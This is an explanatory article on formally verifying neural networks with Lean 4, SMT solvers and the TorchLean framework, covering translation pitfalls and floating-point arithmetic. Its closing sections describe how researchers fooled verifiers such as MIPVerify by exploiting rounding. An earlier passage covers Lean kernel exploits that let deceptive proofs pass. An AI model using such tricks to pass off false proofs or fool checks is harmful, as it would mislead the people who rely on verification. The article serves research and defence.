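# Verifying neural network computations with Lean 4: translation, convex relaxation and SMT solving

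## What it means to verify a neural network, and what a Lean proof is

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), researchers began with networks that control autonomous systems and later took on image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to see can change the answer. Verification relies mainly on two kinds of software. Solvers search automatically for an input that breaks the claim. Proof assistants, such as Lean 4, check each step of a proof written by a person or a program.

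### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a function that takes a list of numbers to another list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A very common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The value that enters a ReLU is its pre-activation. With one hidden layer, the whole network is

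f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

and once training has fixed the weights W and the constants b, a claim about f is a claim about arithmetic.

Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output y:

```
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y  = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
```

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the input region is a square. The property is that y is at most 2.5 everywhere on the square.

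The property is true, and the proof takes four cases. If z1 and z2 are both positive, the x2 terms cancel and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only z1 is positive, y = x1 + x2, and if only z2 is positive, y = x1 − x2; both are at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The network reaches 2 when x1 = 1, whatever x2 is, so the true maximum is 2.

Testing a thousand inputs would have suggested the same conclusion but proved nothing about the rest of the square, which contains infinitely many points. When a network has many input variables, testing even a coarse grid is infeasible. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so trying just two values for each pixel would require 2^784 images, or about 10^236.

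Most properties that people verify have the same shape as this one. Cordeiro and colleagues write it with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

In the example, P means that x lies in the square, and Q means that y ≤ 2.5. For robustness, P means that x lies within a small distance ε of a chosen input x̂, and Q means that f(x) lies within δ of f(x̂). The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a collision-avoidance network that takes five measurements of the position and speed of two aircraft and outputs one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for the original benchmark. In the third, P means that the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and Q means that the network does not output "clear of conflict".

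A statement of the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" is false exactly when it has a counterexample, an x that satisfies P(x) but not Q(f(x)). Proving the property therefore means showing that no counterexample exists. For the small network, this means showing that the constraints −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 2.5 have no common solution.

A third party can check a counterexample much more easily than a claim that none exists. If 2.5 is replaced by 1.9, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by putting the point (1, 0) into the network and getting 2. Showing that no counterexample exists requires an argument that covers the whole region.

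A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every query it accepts. A program that tries a thousand random inputs and reports "proved" when they all pass is unsound. A program that always reports "unknown" is sound but useless. Methods that compute an upper bound on the true maximum of y are more useful, and they are sound but incomplete. A bound of 2.4 proves the property, but a bound of 3 leaves it undecided, since the true maximum could be 2 (as it is here) or 2.9.

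### Lean 4

Soundness in this sense is a property of the method as described on paper. The program that implements it can still have bugs, and a proof assistant is meant to guard against them.

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant in one. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Lean's reference manual gives the aim as combining a small logical core, which other people can implement independently, with the convenience of automated solvers. A very short Lean theorem looks like this:

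```lean
theorem relu_nonneg (z : ℝ) : 0 ≤ max z 0 := le_max_right z 0
```

The part before the `:=` is the statement that, for any real number z, the larger of z and 0 (which is ReLU of z) is at least 0. The proof comes after the `:=` and applies an existing theorem, `le_max_right`, to z and 0.

Lean treats propositions as types. In most programming languages a type is something like "integer" or "list of strings", and the compiler checks that each value has the type the programmer declared. In Lean the proposition `0 ≤ max z 0` is also a type, and Lean's *Axioms* states that any expression of such a type counts as a proof of the proposition. A fairly simple program can therefore check a proof by checking that an expression has the right type.

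Users almost always write long proofs with *tactics* rather than as bare expressions. Tactics are commands such as "split into these cases" or "finish by linear arithmetic", and each one is a program that constructs part of the underlying expression. Users also rely heavily on Mathlib, the community's library of formalised mathematics, which supplies the real numbers and thousands of facts about them.

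The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks the finished expression. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking that they are correct. This division makes complicated automation safe to use, because if an accidental bug in a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it.

A Lean proof can rely on axioms, which are statements declared without proof. A single false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, a user who declares `False` as an axiom can then prove 2 = 5 in one line. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three well-understood axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any non-empty type). The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists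 every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete.

The main question this leaves open is what the theorem says. Lean's guide to validating proofs separates that question from whether the theorem has a valid proof, and the kernel checks only the proof. If someone copies the network into Lean with a plus sign where a minus should be, the kernel will accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

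The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) reported a flaw that let a malicious program get a proof of `False` past the kernel. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) fixed another flaw, in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An attacker could exploit this one even against the strictest procedure in Lean's guide, which uses a tool named comparator to build the suspect proof in a sandbox, compare its statement with a trusted copy and replay the proof through one or more checkers. The August release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list several more kernel fixes, including one for another soundness bug that affected comparator's users.

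These bugs are less serious than they sound for someone proving a bound on a network with standard tactics, because the two July exploits required a deliberate attempt to deceive the kernel. But Lean's guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so the risk remains for anyone who has a language model write the proof. The usual remedy is a second, independent checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one written in Lean itself, which can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Another checker, nanoda, is written in Rust and did not share the bug that Lean 4.32.2 fixed, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests a growing set of such checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

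### Three strengths of result

People describe results of quite different strength as "verified in Lean". Following one computation through all of them is the easiest way to see the difference.

Suppose a Lean function `check` takes a network and a number c, does some arithmetic on fractions, and returns true or false. Suppose also that we have proved, for every network and every c, that if `check` returns true, the network's output is at most c on the whole input region. To prove that y ≤ 2.5 for the small network, we then only need to show that `check` returns true for that network and 2.5.

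The strongest option is to have the kernel evaluate `check` by Lean's own rules of computation, for instance through the tactic `decide`. This produces a kernel proof, which relies only on trusting the kernel and the standard axioms. However, it is slow, because the kernel computes by rewriting expressions and a realistic network needs an enormous number of multiplications.

The tactic `native_decide` avoids the slow part by compiling `check` to machine code, running it and, if the answer is true, adding that answer to the logic as an axiom. The kernel checks the rest of the proof as usual. The theorem then also depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler and of every faster, hand-written implementation that a library substitutes for a function's logical definition.

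The weakest option is an executable check, which means running `check` and seeing that it returns "true". This may be excellent evidence, and it may be all that is feasible for a large network, but it produces no theorem y ≤ 2.5 for `#print axioms` to examine. Without a proof that `check` is correct, the evidence is weaker still, because `check` is then just a test program written in Lean.

| | What evaluates the check | What `#print axioms` lists | What one trusts besides the kernel |
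|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel proof | The kernel | At most the three standard axioms | Nothing further |
| Proof by `native_decide` | Compiled code, while Lean builds the proof | Also one axiom per native computation | The compiler and the fast implementations |
| Executable check | Compiled code, when someone runs it | No theorem to list axioms for | The compiler, the fast implementations, the person who ran it and, if unproved, the check itself |

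In 2026, Lean's developers changed how `native_decide` works, so older descriptions of it are now misleading. Up to version 4.28, the kernel called compiled code while checking the proof, and every theorem proved this way listed the same general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In February, Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic would instead run the computation itself and record the result as a separate axiom. The change arrived with the first release candidate of version 4.29.0. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), `Lean.trustCompiler` will no longer appear in a theorem's list of axioms. The list instead includes a generated name containing `_native.native_decide`, which a reader can look up to see the exact equation that depends on trusting the compiled code.

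This makes the dependence easier to audit but requires the same amount of trust as before. Searching the axiom list for `Lean.trustCompiler` was once a reasonable way to catch native proofs, but it misses every one that a current version of Lean produces. It is safer to check whether the list contains anything other than the three standard axioms.

Trusting the compiler can let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example. The security firm had found a string-slicing function whose logical definition and compiled version disagreed. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation proved one result and `native_decide` proved the other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's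 Last Theorem. The bug affected all stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` did display the extra axiom.

A fast bound checker relies on compiled arithmetic and arrays just as this proof relied on compiled strings, so it carries the same kind of risk, although bounding a neural network is unlikely to involve slicing strings at extremely large positions. A `native_decide` theorem deserves a good deal of confidence, but less than a kernel proof.

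### Solvers, and why one would want Lean as well

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Given the constraints of the small network together with y > 2.5, it should return "unsat", meaning no solution exists and the property holds. Given y > 1.9 instead, it should return "sat" and a counterexample such as (1, 0). The solver splits the formula into cases and eliminates them, much as the hand proof did. Specialised verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN handle the same kind of query for neural networks, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020.

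The best reason to prove results in Lean, even though such tools exist and are fast, is the unequal evidence described earlier. A user can check a counterexample by rerunning the network on it, but accepting a bare "unsat" means trusting a large and heavily optimised program. Even respected solvers can return wrong answers. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a leading SMT solver that could invalidate the verification of cryptographic programs. The bug casts no doubt on any particular network result, because it was in arithmetic over finite fields, which queries about ordinary networks do not use.

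Exactly what the solver has proved can also be unclear. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property, have no formally defined meaning, so it is impossible to prove that a tool reading them is sound. A network is also usually one component of a larger system, such as an aircraft controller. A theorem in a proof assistant can serve as a step in a proof about the whole system, whereas solver output can do so only if someone first decides to trust it.

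Other programs can search for a proof, leaving Lean to check it. In *TorchLean*, a framework for writing and verifying networks in Lean, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) treat outside solvers as untrusted producers of certificates, which Lean then checks. They attribute much of the difficulty to the conversions between the trained network and the object that a verifier analyses. An exporter can drop a branch of the program or change a padding convention, so that the proof is valid but applies to a different network from the one being run.

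## Translating a network and its property into Lean and into solver input

A trained PyTorch model consists of a Python class and a file of weights. Neither Lean nor an SMT solver can use these directly, so someone has to restate the model in a form they can use, and any proof is about the restatement. TorchLean is a useful example because George and colleagues prove some of the steps and list the ones they don't.

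### From Python to a list of operations

A verifier needs one fixed formula, but a Python program can branch on its data or loop an unpredictable number of times. A common way to get the formula is *tracing*, or running the model on a sample input and recording each tensor operation. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a vector or matrix.) According to PyTorch, its tracer, Dynamo, executes a function and records a linear sequence of instructions without control flow.

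Leaving out the control flow can change the function. Take this model:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return torch.relu(x)
    return -x
```

A simple tracer that runs the program on (1, 1) takes the first branch and records only the ReLU. The program maps (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but the recorded graph maps it to (0, 0), so a theorem about the graph can be false of the program. `torch.compile` avoids this by breaking the graph at an `if` that depends on the data. According to PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting*, the compiler compiles what it has recorded so far, runs the unsupported code, and then starts a new graph. The compiled program still gives the right answers, but a verifier gets several fragments instead of one function.

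In TorchLean, the user adds the decorator `@torchlean.compile` to a model written in PyTorch or in JAX, another Python framework. According to the project's README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the first call captures the computation for the whole batch as a graph and checks the graph's structure and types. Later compatible calls reuse that graph. The user gets an error if the capture encounters something unsupported or a check fails.

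The result of a capture is a list of operations. For the two-ReLU network it looks like this:

```
id   operation   parents   shape   value
0    input       –         [2]     (x1, x2)
1    linear      0         [2]     (x1 + x2, x1 − x2)
2    relu        1         [2]     (ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2))
3    linear      2         [1]     y
```

Each line defines one value, a rule compiler writers call *static single assignment*. A line can use only values with smaller ids. This ordering rules out cycles, so a program can evaluate the list from top to bottom, and a proof can use induction, showing that the claim holds for each line if it holds for all earlier lines.

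The file that passes from Python to Lean is JSON with the same columns, except for the values. TorchLean's *NN.Runtime.PyTorch.Import.TorchExport* documents the importer. A Python adapter first translates PyTorch's operator names into TorchLean's own tags, such as `relu` or `matmul`. The Lean parser then accepts the file only if it recognises every tag, the ids are in order, each operation has the right number of inputs, and each declared shape matches the shape Lean infers. A small theorem in Lean shows that any graph the parser accepts is well-shaped.

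Weights have to be imported separately because PyTorch saves them in an archive format tied to Python's object system. TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* argues against parsing such files in Lean, so Python adapters rewrite the numbers as JSON. TorchLean's *PyTorch Round-Trip* describes an import for three fixed model families (fully connected, convolutional and transformer encoder) in which Lean checks the name, order and shape of every parameter. If Lean expects an 8 by 2 matrix and the file contains a 2 by 8 one, the import fails. But an accidentally transposed 8 by 8 matrix would get through because its shape doesn't change.

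### Tensors with their shapes in the type

TorchLean can infer shapes so readily because a tensor's shape is part of its Lean type. George and colleagues give these definitions:

```lean
inductive Shape where
  | scalar : Shape
  | dim : Nat → Shape → Shape

inductive Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type where
  | scalar : α → Tensor α .scalar
  | dim : ∀ {n s}, (Fin n → Tensor α s) → Tensor α (.dim n s)
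```

The letter α stands for the kind of number in the tensor, and `Fin n` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. A shape is either a single number or n copies of a smaller shape, so a 2 by 3 matrix has the shape `dim 2 (dim 3 scalar)`. The matrix is a function that takes a row number, 0 or 1, and returns a row. Each row is a function that takes a column number and returns an entry.

Representing a matrix as a function makes proofs much shorter. To prove that tensor addition is commutative, one proves it for single numbers, then for n copies of a shape, assuming it holds for that shape. With flat arrays, the same proof would need index arithmetic at every step. The function representation is slow to run, so TorchLean converts tensors to arrays when it has to run something.

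Because the shape is in the type, a layer that turns two numbers into eight has a different type from one that turns two into four, and composing layers whose shapes don't match is a type error. George and colleagues cite an empirical study that found shape faults to be among the most common bugs in deep learning code. The type check doesn't catch mistakes that leave the shapes unchanged.

### The meaning of the graph and the lowering theorem

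TorchLean defines a function on tensors for every operation tag. For `linear` with weights W, constants b and input x, the i-th output is b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j. The *denotation* of a graph G, written ⟦G⟧, is the function computed by evaluating its nodes in order. On the input (1, 0), node 1 of the small network is (1, 1), node 2 is also (1, 1), and node 3 is 2.

The type α can be the real numbers, a model of 32-bit floating-point numbers, or intervals. The list of operations is the same in each case, so a node has the same id in a verifier that computes with intervals and in a theorem about real numbers.

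George and colleagues also prove that *backpropagation*, the usual algorithm for differentiating a network, gives the true derivative of ⟦G⟧ (strictly, the transpose of the derivative applied to a chosen vector), provided that each operation's own derivative rule is correct. At the input (0.5, 0.2), both ReLUs of the small network are active. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output, carries (1, 1) back through the ReLUs, and multiplies by the transposed weights to get (2, 0), which matches y = 2·x1. At (0, 0), both pre-activations are zero, where ReLU has no derivative, so the theorem doesn't apply. According to the current README, the operators that take a fixed number of inputs have 166 inputs in total, and Lean now has a derivative proof for each one at points where the derivative exists. Some safety properties, such as the stability of a controller, involve derivatives and need the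 backpropagation theorem.

Few people would want to write a graph by hand. In the syntax of the current README, the architecture of the small network is:

```lean
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 2,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 2 1
  ]
```

Turning a program into a graph is called *lowering*, and a mistake here would be as damaging as a mistake in an exporter. George and colleagues therefore prove a forward lowering theorem, numbered B.1 in their paper. For a program p in the supported fragment, parameters θ and every input x:

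Eval_ir(lower(p, θ), x) = Eval_src(p, θ, x)

The left side evaluates the lowered graph and the right side evaluates the original program. Both evaluators return either a tensor or an explicit error, such as a shape mismatch, so the equation also guarantees that lowering never turns a failing program into a graph that returns a tensor. The proof goes through the program one operation at a time. For each node that lowering adds to the list, it must show that the node uses only earlier ids, has the right shape and computes the same thing as the operation it came from.

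The fragment contains only *first-order forward* programs. "Forward" means that they compute outputs rather than gradients. "First-order" means that each program is plain data, such as "ReLU of linear of input 0", which a proof can analyze case by case. TorchLean's general programs are Lean functions that work with any backend supplying the basic operations, and a Lean proof can't analyze an arbitrary function's source code in this way. George and colleagues leave a theorem for all such programs to future work, and expect it to need either a different encoding or a considerably heavier proof technique.

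They do have a partial substitute for programs that run step by step, as PyTorch code normally does. They prove that, for any single run, there is a graph with the same intermediate values and gradients. If the program contains a branch, however, a run on another input may correspond to a different graph.

Some programs don't fit the graph format at all:

- **Loops and branches that depend on the data.** TorchLean can unroll a loop if its length is known in advance. A recurrent network that reads 20 words becomes 20 copies of the same cell, and a theorem about that graph doesn't cover a 21-word input.
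- **General indexing.** Looking up row 3 of a table is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere, so TorchLean can express simple lookups as matrix products. Slices whose size depends on the data remain outside.
- **Hidden state.** Batch normalisation, for example, keeps running averages that change during training. The graph must be a pure function, so TorchLean makes such updates outside it.

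The lowering theorem also doesn't apply to models imported from PyTorch, however large the fragment is. The theorem compares a graph with a program written in Lean, but a PyTorch model is captured directly as a graph, so there is no Lean program to compare it with.

### What a successful import leaves open

According to TorchLean's README, the import checks concern the imported graph and don't prove that it matches the Python program or is correct on every input.

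Suppose an exporter gets one sign wrong in the small network, so that z2 becomes x1 + x2 instead of x1 − x2. The ids, tags and shapes are unchanged, and Lean accepts the file. The imported network now computes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which reaches 4 at (1, 1), so it violates the property y ≤ 2.5. Here the failed proof would at least alert the user. A translation error is more worrying when the deployed network violates the property but the mistranslated one satisfies it.

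Comparing outputs on sample inputs catches many errors, but it misses any that don't change the output at those inputs. For example, the correct network and the one with the wrong sign both return 2 at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) they return 1 and 2 respectively.

Errors in the adapter that assigns TorchLean's tags can be even harder to notice. GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, has an exact form and an approximation based on tanh. If an adapter tagged the exact form as the approximation, the graph's outputs would match the original network's to several digits on most inputs, and the graph would pass every structural check.

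A user can narrow the gap by deploying the compiled model, because PyTorch then runs the captured computation rather than the original Python code. Writing the model in Lean from the start removes the import, but George and colleagues acknowledge that generating C or Rust code from the graph to run the model on an embedded device is another translation to justify.

Anyone relying on a TorchLean theorem should also record which version it came from. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package index, lists v1.0 on 11 May 2026 for Lean 4.29.0, v1.3 on 14 July for Lean 4.32.0, and a further build on 4 August, also for 4.32.0. The August build therefore lacks the two kernel fixes from Lean 4.32.1 and 4.32.2, although this matters little unless a proof was written to deceive the kernel. An earlier TorchLean README for Lean 4.32.0, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes lowering proofs whose coverage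 "grows operation by operation" and a code base organised under the name `NN`. The current README describes four separate libraries with new names, so code written for the summer's releases may need changes to compile.

### The worked example in Lean

For a network this small, one can skip the graph and write the function straight into Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def net (x1 x2 : ℝ) : ℝ :=
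  max (x1 + x2) 0 + max (x1 - x2) 0

theorem net_le (x1 x2 : ℝ)
    (h1 : -1 ≤ x1) (h2 : x1 ≤ 1)
    (h3 : -1 ≤ x2) (h4 : x2 ≤ 1) :
    net x1 x2 ≤ 5 / 2 := by
  unfold net
  rcases max_cases (x1 + x2) 0 with ⟨a, ha⟩ | ⟨a, ha⟩ <;>
  rcases max_cases (x1 - x2) 0 with ⟨b, hb⟩ | ⟨b, hb⟩ <;>
  linarith
```

The keyword `noncomputable` marks a function that Lean should not compile, here because real numbers have infinitely many digits. The hypotheses `h1` to `h4` restrict the input to the square, and the line before `:= by` is the property. The proof uses the same four cases as the hand argument. The Mathlib theorem `max_cases` splits on which of two numbers is larger, and the tactic `linarith` proves each case by combining linear inequalities.

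This theorem is about `net`, which has not yet been connected to the captured graph G. Applying it to G requires a lemma that ⟦G⟧(x1, x2) = `net x1 x2` for all inputs. In this example, proving the lemma should take little more than unfolding the definitions. For a network with thousands of weights, nobody would write `net` by hand, so one would state the theorem about ⟦G⟧ directly.

### The worked example in SMT-LIB

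SMT-LIB is the standard input language of SMT solvers. It puts the operator before its arguments, so `(+ x1 x2)` means x1 + x2:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun y () Real
  (+ (relu (+ x1 x2)) (relu (- x1 x2))))
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
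(assert (> y 2.5))
(check-sat)
```

The first line sets the solver's logic to linear arithmetic over the reals without quantifiers, and `ite` means "if, then, else". The last assertion is the negation of the property.

The reversal is necessary because the Lean theorem is about all inputs, while the solver searches for one assignment of numbers to x1 and x2 that makes every assertion true. The file therefore describes a counterexample, an input in the square with an output above 2.5. If the solver returns "unsat", no such input exists, which proves the property.

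Negating the property is easy to get wrong. The property 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.5 fails if *either* bound fails, so the file should assert "y < 0 or y > 2.5". Asserting both y < 0 and y > 2.5 gives "unsat" for every network, because no number is both negative and greater than 2.5. The same mistake can occur with classifiers. To show that an image keeps its label among ten classes, one must rule out inputs where *any* of the other nine scores reaches the correct one. If the file asserts all nine comparisons together, "unsat" shows only that the correct class's score always exceeds at least one other.

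A mistake in the region can be just as misleading. If someone swaps the limits and writes x1 ≤ −1 and x1 ≥ 1, no input satisfies the assertions and the answer is again "unsat". Lean has the same problem, since `linarith` will prove anything from contradictory hypotheses. This mistake is easy to check for. If one deletes the assertion about y, the solver should answer "sat". In Lean, one can prove that a particular point, such as (0, 0), satisfies all the hypotheses.

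### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Writing a large network out as an SMT-LIB formula is clumsy, and specialised verifiers usually take two files instead. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for the network. An ONNX file contains a graph much like the list above, with nodes that apply named operators and have no side effects. VNN-LIB is a format for the property, in the style of SMT-LIB. Every benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, pairs an ONNX file with a VNN-LIB file. In the first version of VNN-LIB, the property of the small network looks like this:

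```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

Like the SMT-LIB file, it describes a counterexample. The last line uses ≥ rather than >, so an "unsat" result proves the slightly stronger claim that y is strictly below 2.5. On its own, the file has many solutions, such as Y_0 = 3 with both inputs set to 0. Only the ONNX file relates Y_0 to X_0 and X_1. The variables are matched to the network by position, so X_0 is its first input and Y_0 is its first output.

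George and colleagues describe VNN-LIB as defining both the syntax and the meaning of a query. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint by Cordeiro and colleagues that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX has a formally defined meaning. The disagreement may be partly because the meaning of Y_0 in a VNN-LIB query depends on the ONNX operators. Even with a precise property file, the query is only as well defined as those operators.

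TorchLean uses a Python script that reads both files and writes one JSON bundle with the graph, the weights, the input region and the property. Lean builds its own graph from the bundle and tries to show that the assertions have no solution. It reports "safe" if it succeeds and "unknown" otherwise. The script has not been proved correct, and George and colleagues treat it as an explicit trust boundary.

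### How translations go wrong

A verifier that reads a network from an exchange format such as ONNX can analyse the wrong function if it ignores operator versions. Each ONNX model declares which version of the operator set it uses, because the definitions change between versions. For example, up to version 12, softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, flattened everything after the first dimension by default and normalised it together. Since version 13, it normalises over the last dimension only. For a model that scores 5 classes at each of 10 positions, the old default makes all 50 numbers sum to 1, while the new one makes each group of 5 sum to 1.

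*Broadcasting* is the rule by which frameworks stretch a small tensor to fit a larger one. Suppose a model computes two class scores for each of two images, then adds a bias of 1 to the first class and 2 to the second. If the scores start at 0, each image should end with (1, 2). Applying the bias along the wrong axis gives the first image (1, 1) and the second (2, 2), so the bias never affects which class scores higher. The framework reports no error because the bias fits either axis of a 2 by 2 table. TorchLean makes every broadcast an explicit operation in the graph, so a reader can find the mistake, but Lean's type checker can't detect it when the two dimensions are equal.

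Padding goes wrong in a similar way. A convolution slides a small filter over an image, and zeros at the border supply the missing neighbours. Suppose the filter adds up three neighbouring pixels, moves two pixels at a time, and is applied to the row (1, 2, 3, 4). TensorFlow's "same" padding puts a single zero on the right and gives (6, 7). PyTorch with a padding of 1 puts a zero at each end and gives (3, 9). Both outputs have length two, so checking shapes won't reveal that a converter has confused the conventions.

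Language models have a *causal mask*, which stops each position from using later words when it predicts the next one. If the mask is off by one, the model can see the word it should be predicting. Its scores on stored text then look excellent, but a proof about its graph describes a model that reads words that don't exist yet when the system is in use. George and colleagues note that a stale entry in the cache of earlier computations can leak information in the same way. TorchLean includes the mask in the definition of attention, so anyone stating a theorem about attention has to specify the mask, but a person still has to notice if it is the wrong one.

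The exported file often omits preprocessing. Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the network runs. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a proof that covers changes of up to 0.02 in the network's input covers changes of only up to 0.005 in the pixels. Even if the theorem is correct, someone who quotes it as "robust to changes of 0.02" in the pixels overstates the result by a factor of four.

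Most of these errors leave every shape unchanged, so a successful import is weak evidence that the translation is correct. They also tend to change ordinary outputs substantially, so comparing the graph with the original program on a few hundred real inputs would expose many of them. This comparison would miss preprocessing errors, because the exported network agrees with the original and the mistake is in the description of the input region.

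### Importers in Isabelle and Coq, and other Lean libraries

Researchers using other proof assistants faced the import problem before TorchLean. Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for Isabelle/HOL that import trained classifiers from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, and support proofs of their safety and correctness. The tools read a file that the training framework has already written, so an error made while writing the file would carry over into the Isabelle definition.

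Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2025) went further for Coq by formally verifying the converter. TorchLean's import is weaker here because its Python adapter has no such proof. Even a verified converter can produce the wrong network if its input is wrong. If the exporter drops a branch, for example, the converter will correctly translate a network without that branch. Closing this gap fully would require a formal definition of what the original PyTorch or TensorFlow program computes, and proving anything against a definition that large would be very hard. For now, it seems more practical to keep the unproved part small and test it heavily.

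Several other Lean projects address related problems. SciLean is a library for scientific computing with arrays and automatic differentiation. TensorLib is intended to be a verified tensor library and was still under active development when George and colleagues described it. SuperTensor-lean is for the graph rewriting that compilers do after export, and accepts a rewrite rule only with a Lean proof that both sides always evaluate to the same result.

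Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) formalised Hopfield networks, in which units repeatedly update one another until the network settles, and proved in Lean that this process converges. They avoided the layer-by-layer format because a list in which each value depends only on earlier ones does not naturally express a loop that runs until it settles. George and colleagues later proved similar results in TorchLean by treating a single update as the function and reasoning about applying it repeatedly.

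## Real numbers, floating point and the arithmetic a theorem is about

The theorem `net_le` in the previous section bounds a function on the real numbers. A deployed copy of the network would almost certainly use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so each addition or multiplication may round its result. The theorem doesn't cover this rounded computation, and its bound may not hold there.

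A very common format is binary32, the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but between there and 2^25 it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard's default rule breaks the tie by choosing the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 2^24. So

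(2^24 + 1) − 2^24

is 1 over the reals and 0 in the machine.

Feeding this into a ReLU gives a one-unit network:

g(x) = ReLU((x + 2^24) − 2^24)

Over the reals, the large constants cancel, so g(x) = x for x between 0.5 and 1, and Lean can easily prove that g(x) ≥ 0.5. In binary32, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for every x in that range, so g(x) is 0 and the property fails. At the next binary32 number above 1, the sum rounds up to 2^24 + 2 and g(x) jumps to 2.

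Trained networks rarely contain constants like these, and rounding usually does much less damage. In the two-ReLU network, rounding changes the result of each of the three additions by at most one part in 2^24. The output can therefore exceed its true maximum of 2 by at most about 0.00000024, so the property y ≤ 2.5 still holds by a wide margin.

### Attacks on verified networks

An attacker can exploit rounding by looking for an input where the verified property only just holds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) did this to MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness query into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They took an image that MIPVerify had declared robust and dimmed it until the verdict was about to change. They then used the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that came closest to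 changing the label. Finally, they randomly adjusted the perturbed image's pixels, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, until rounding errors in the running network caused it to assign the image to another class.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), on five PyTorch implementations of convolution. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which saves time by rearranging the arithmetic but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. MIPVerify's solver also computes in floating point, so the verifier's rounding, as well as the network's, may have contributed to some of the successful attacks.

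CROWN, a verifier that computes looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so the dimmed images gave no counterexamples to its results. To find counterexamples, Jia and Rinard had to build a network for the purpose. Over the reals, one of its output scores is 0 throughout the region, though with almost no margin, and the rival class has a fixed score of 10⁻⁷. On all five implementations, they found inputs for which rounding raises the first score above the second.

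In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside MIPVerify's solver. They used 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding can erase an added 1 above 2^53, compared with 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic. One unit of their network adds ω, −ω and 1, with ω at least 2^54. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the solver adds the 1 to ω first, it gets 0 and treats the unit as always off. MIPVerify made this error at every setting they tried, with each of three solvers.

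A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, so other versions of the network spread it over many layers as a product of smaller weights. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2.1. Most of these networks fooled the verifier at ω = 2^54, and all of them did at larger values of ω.

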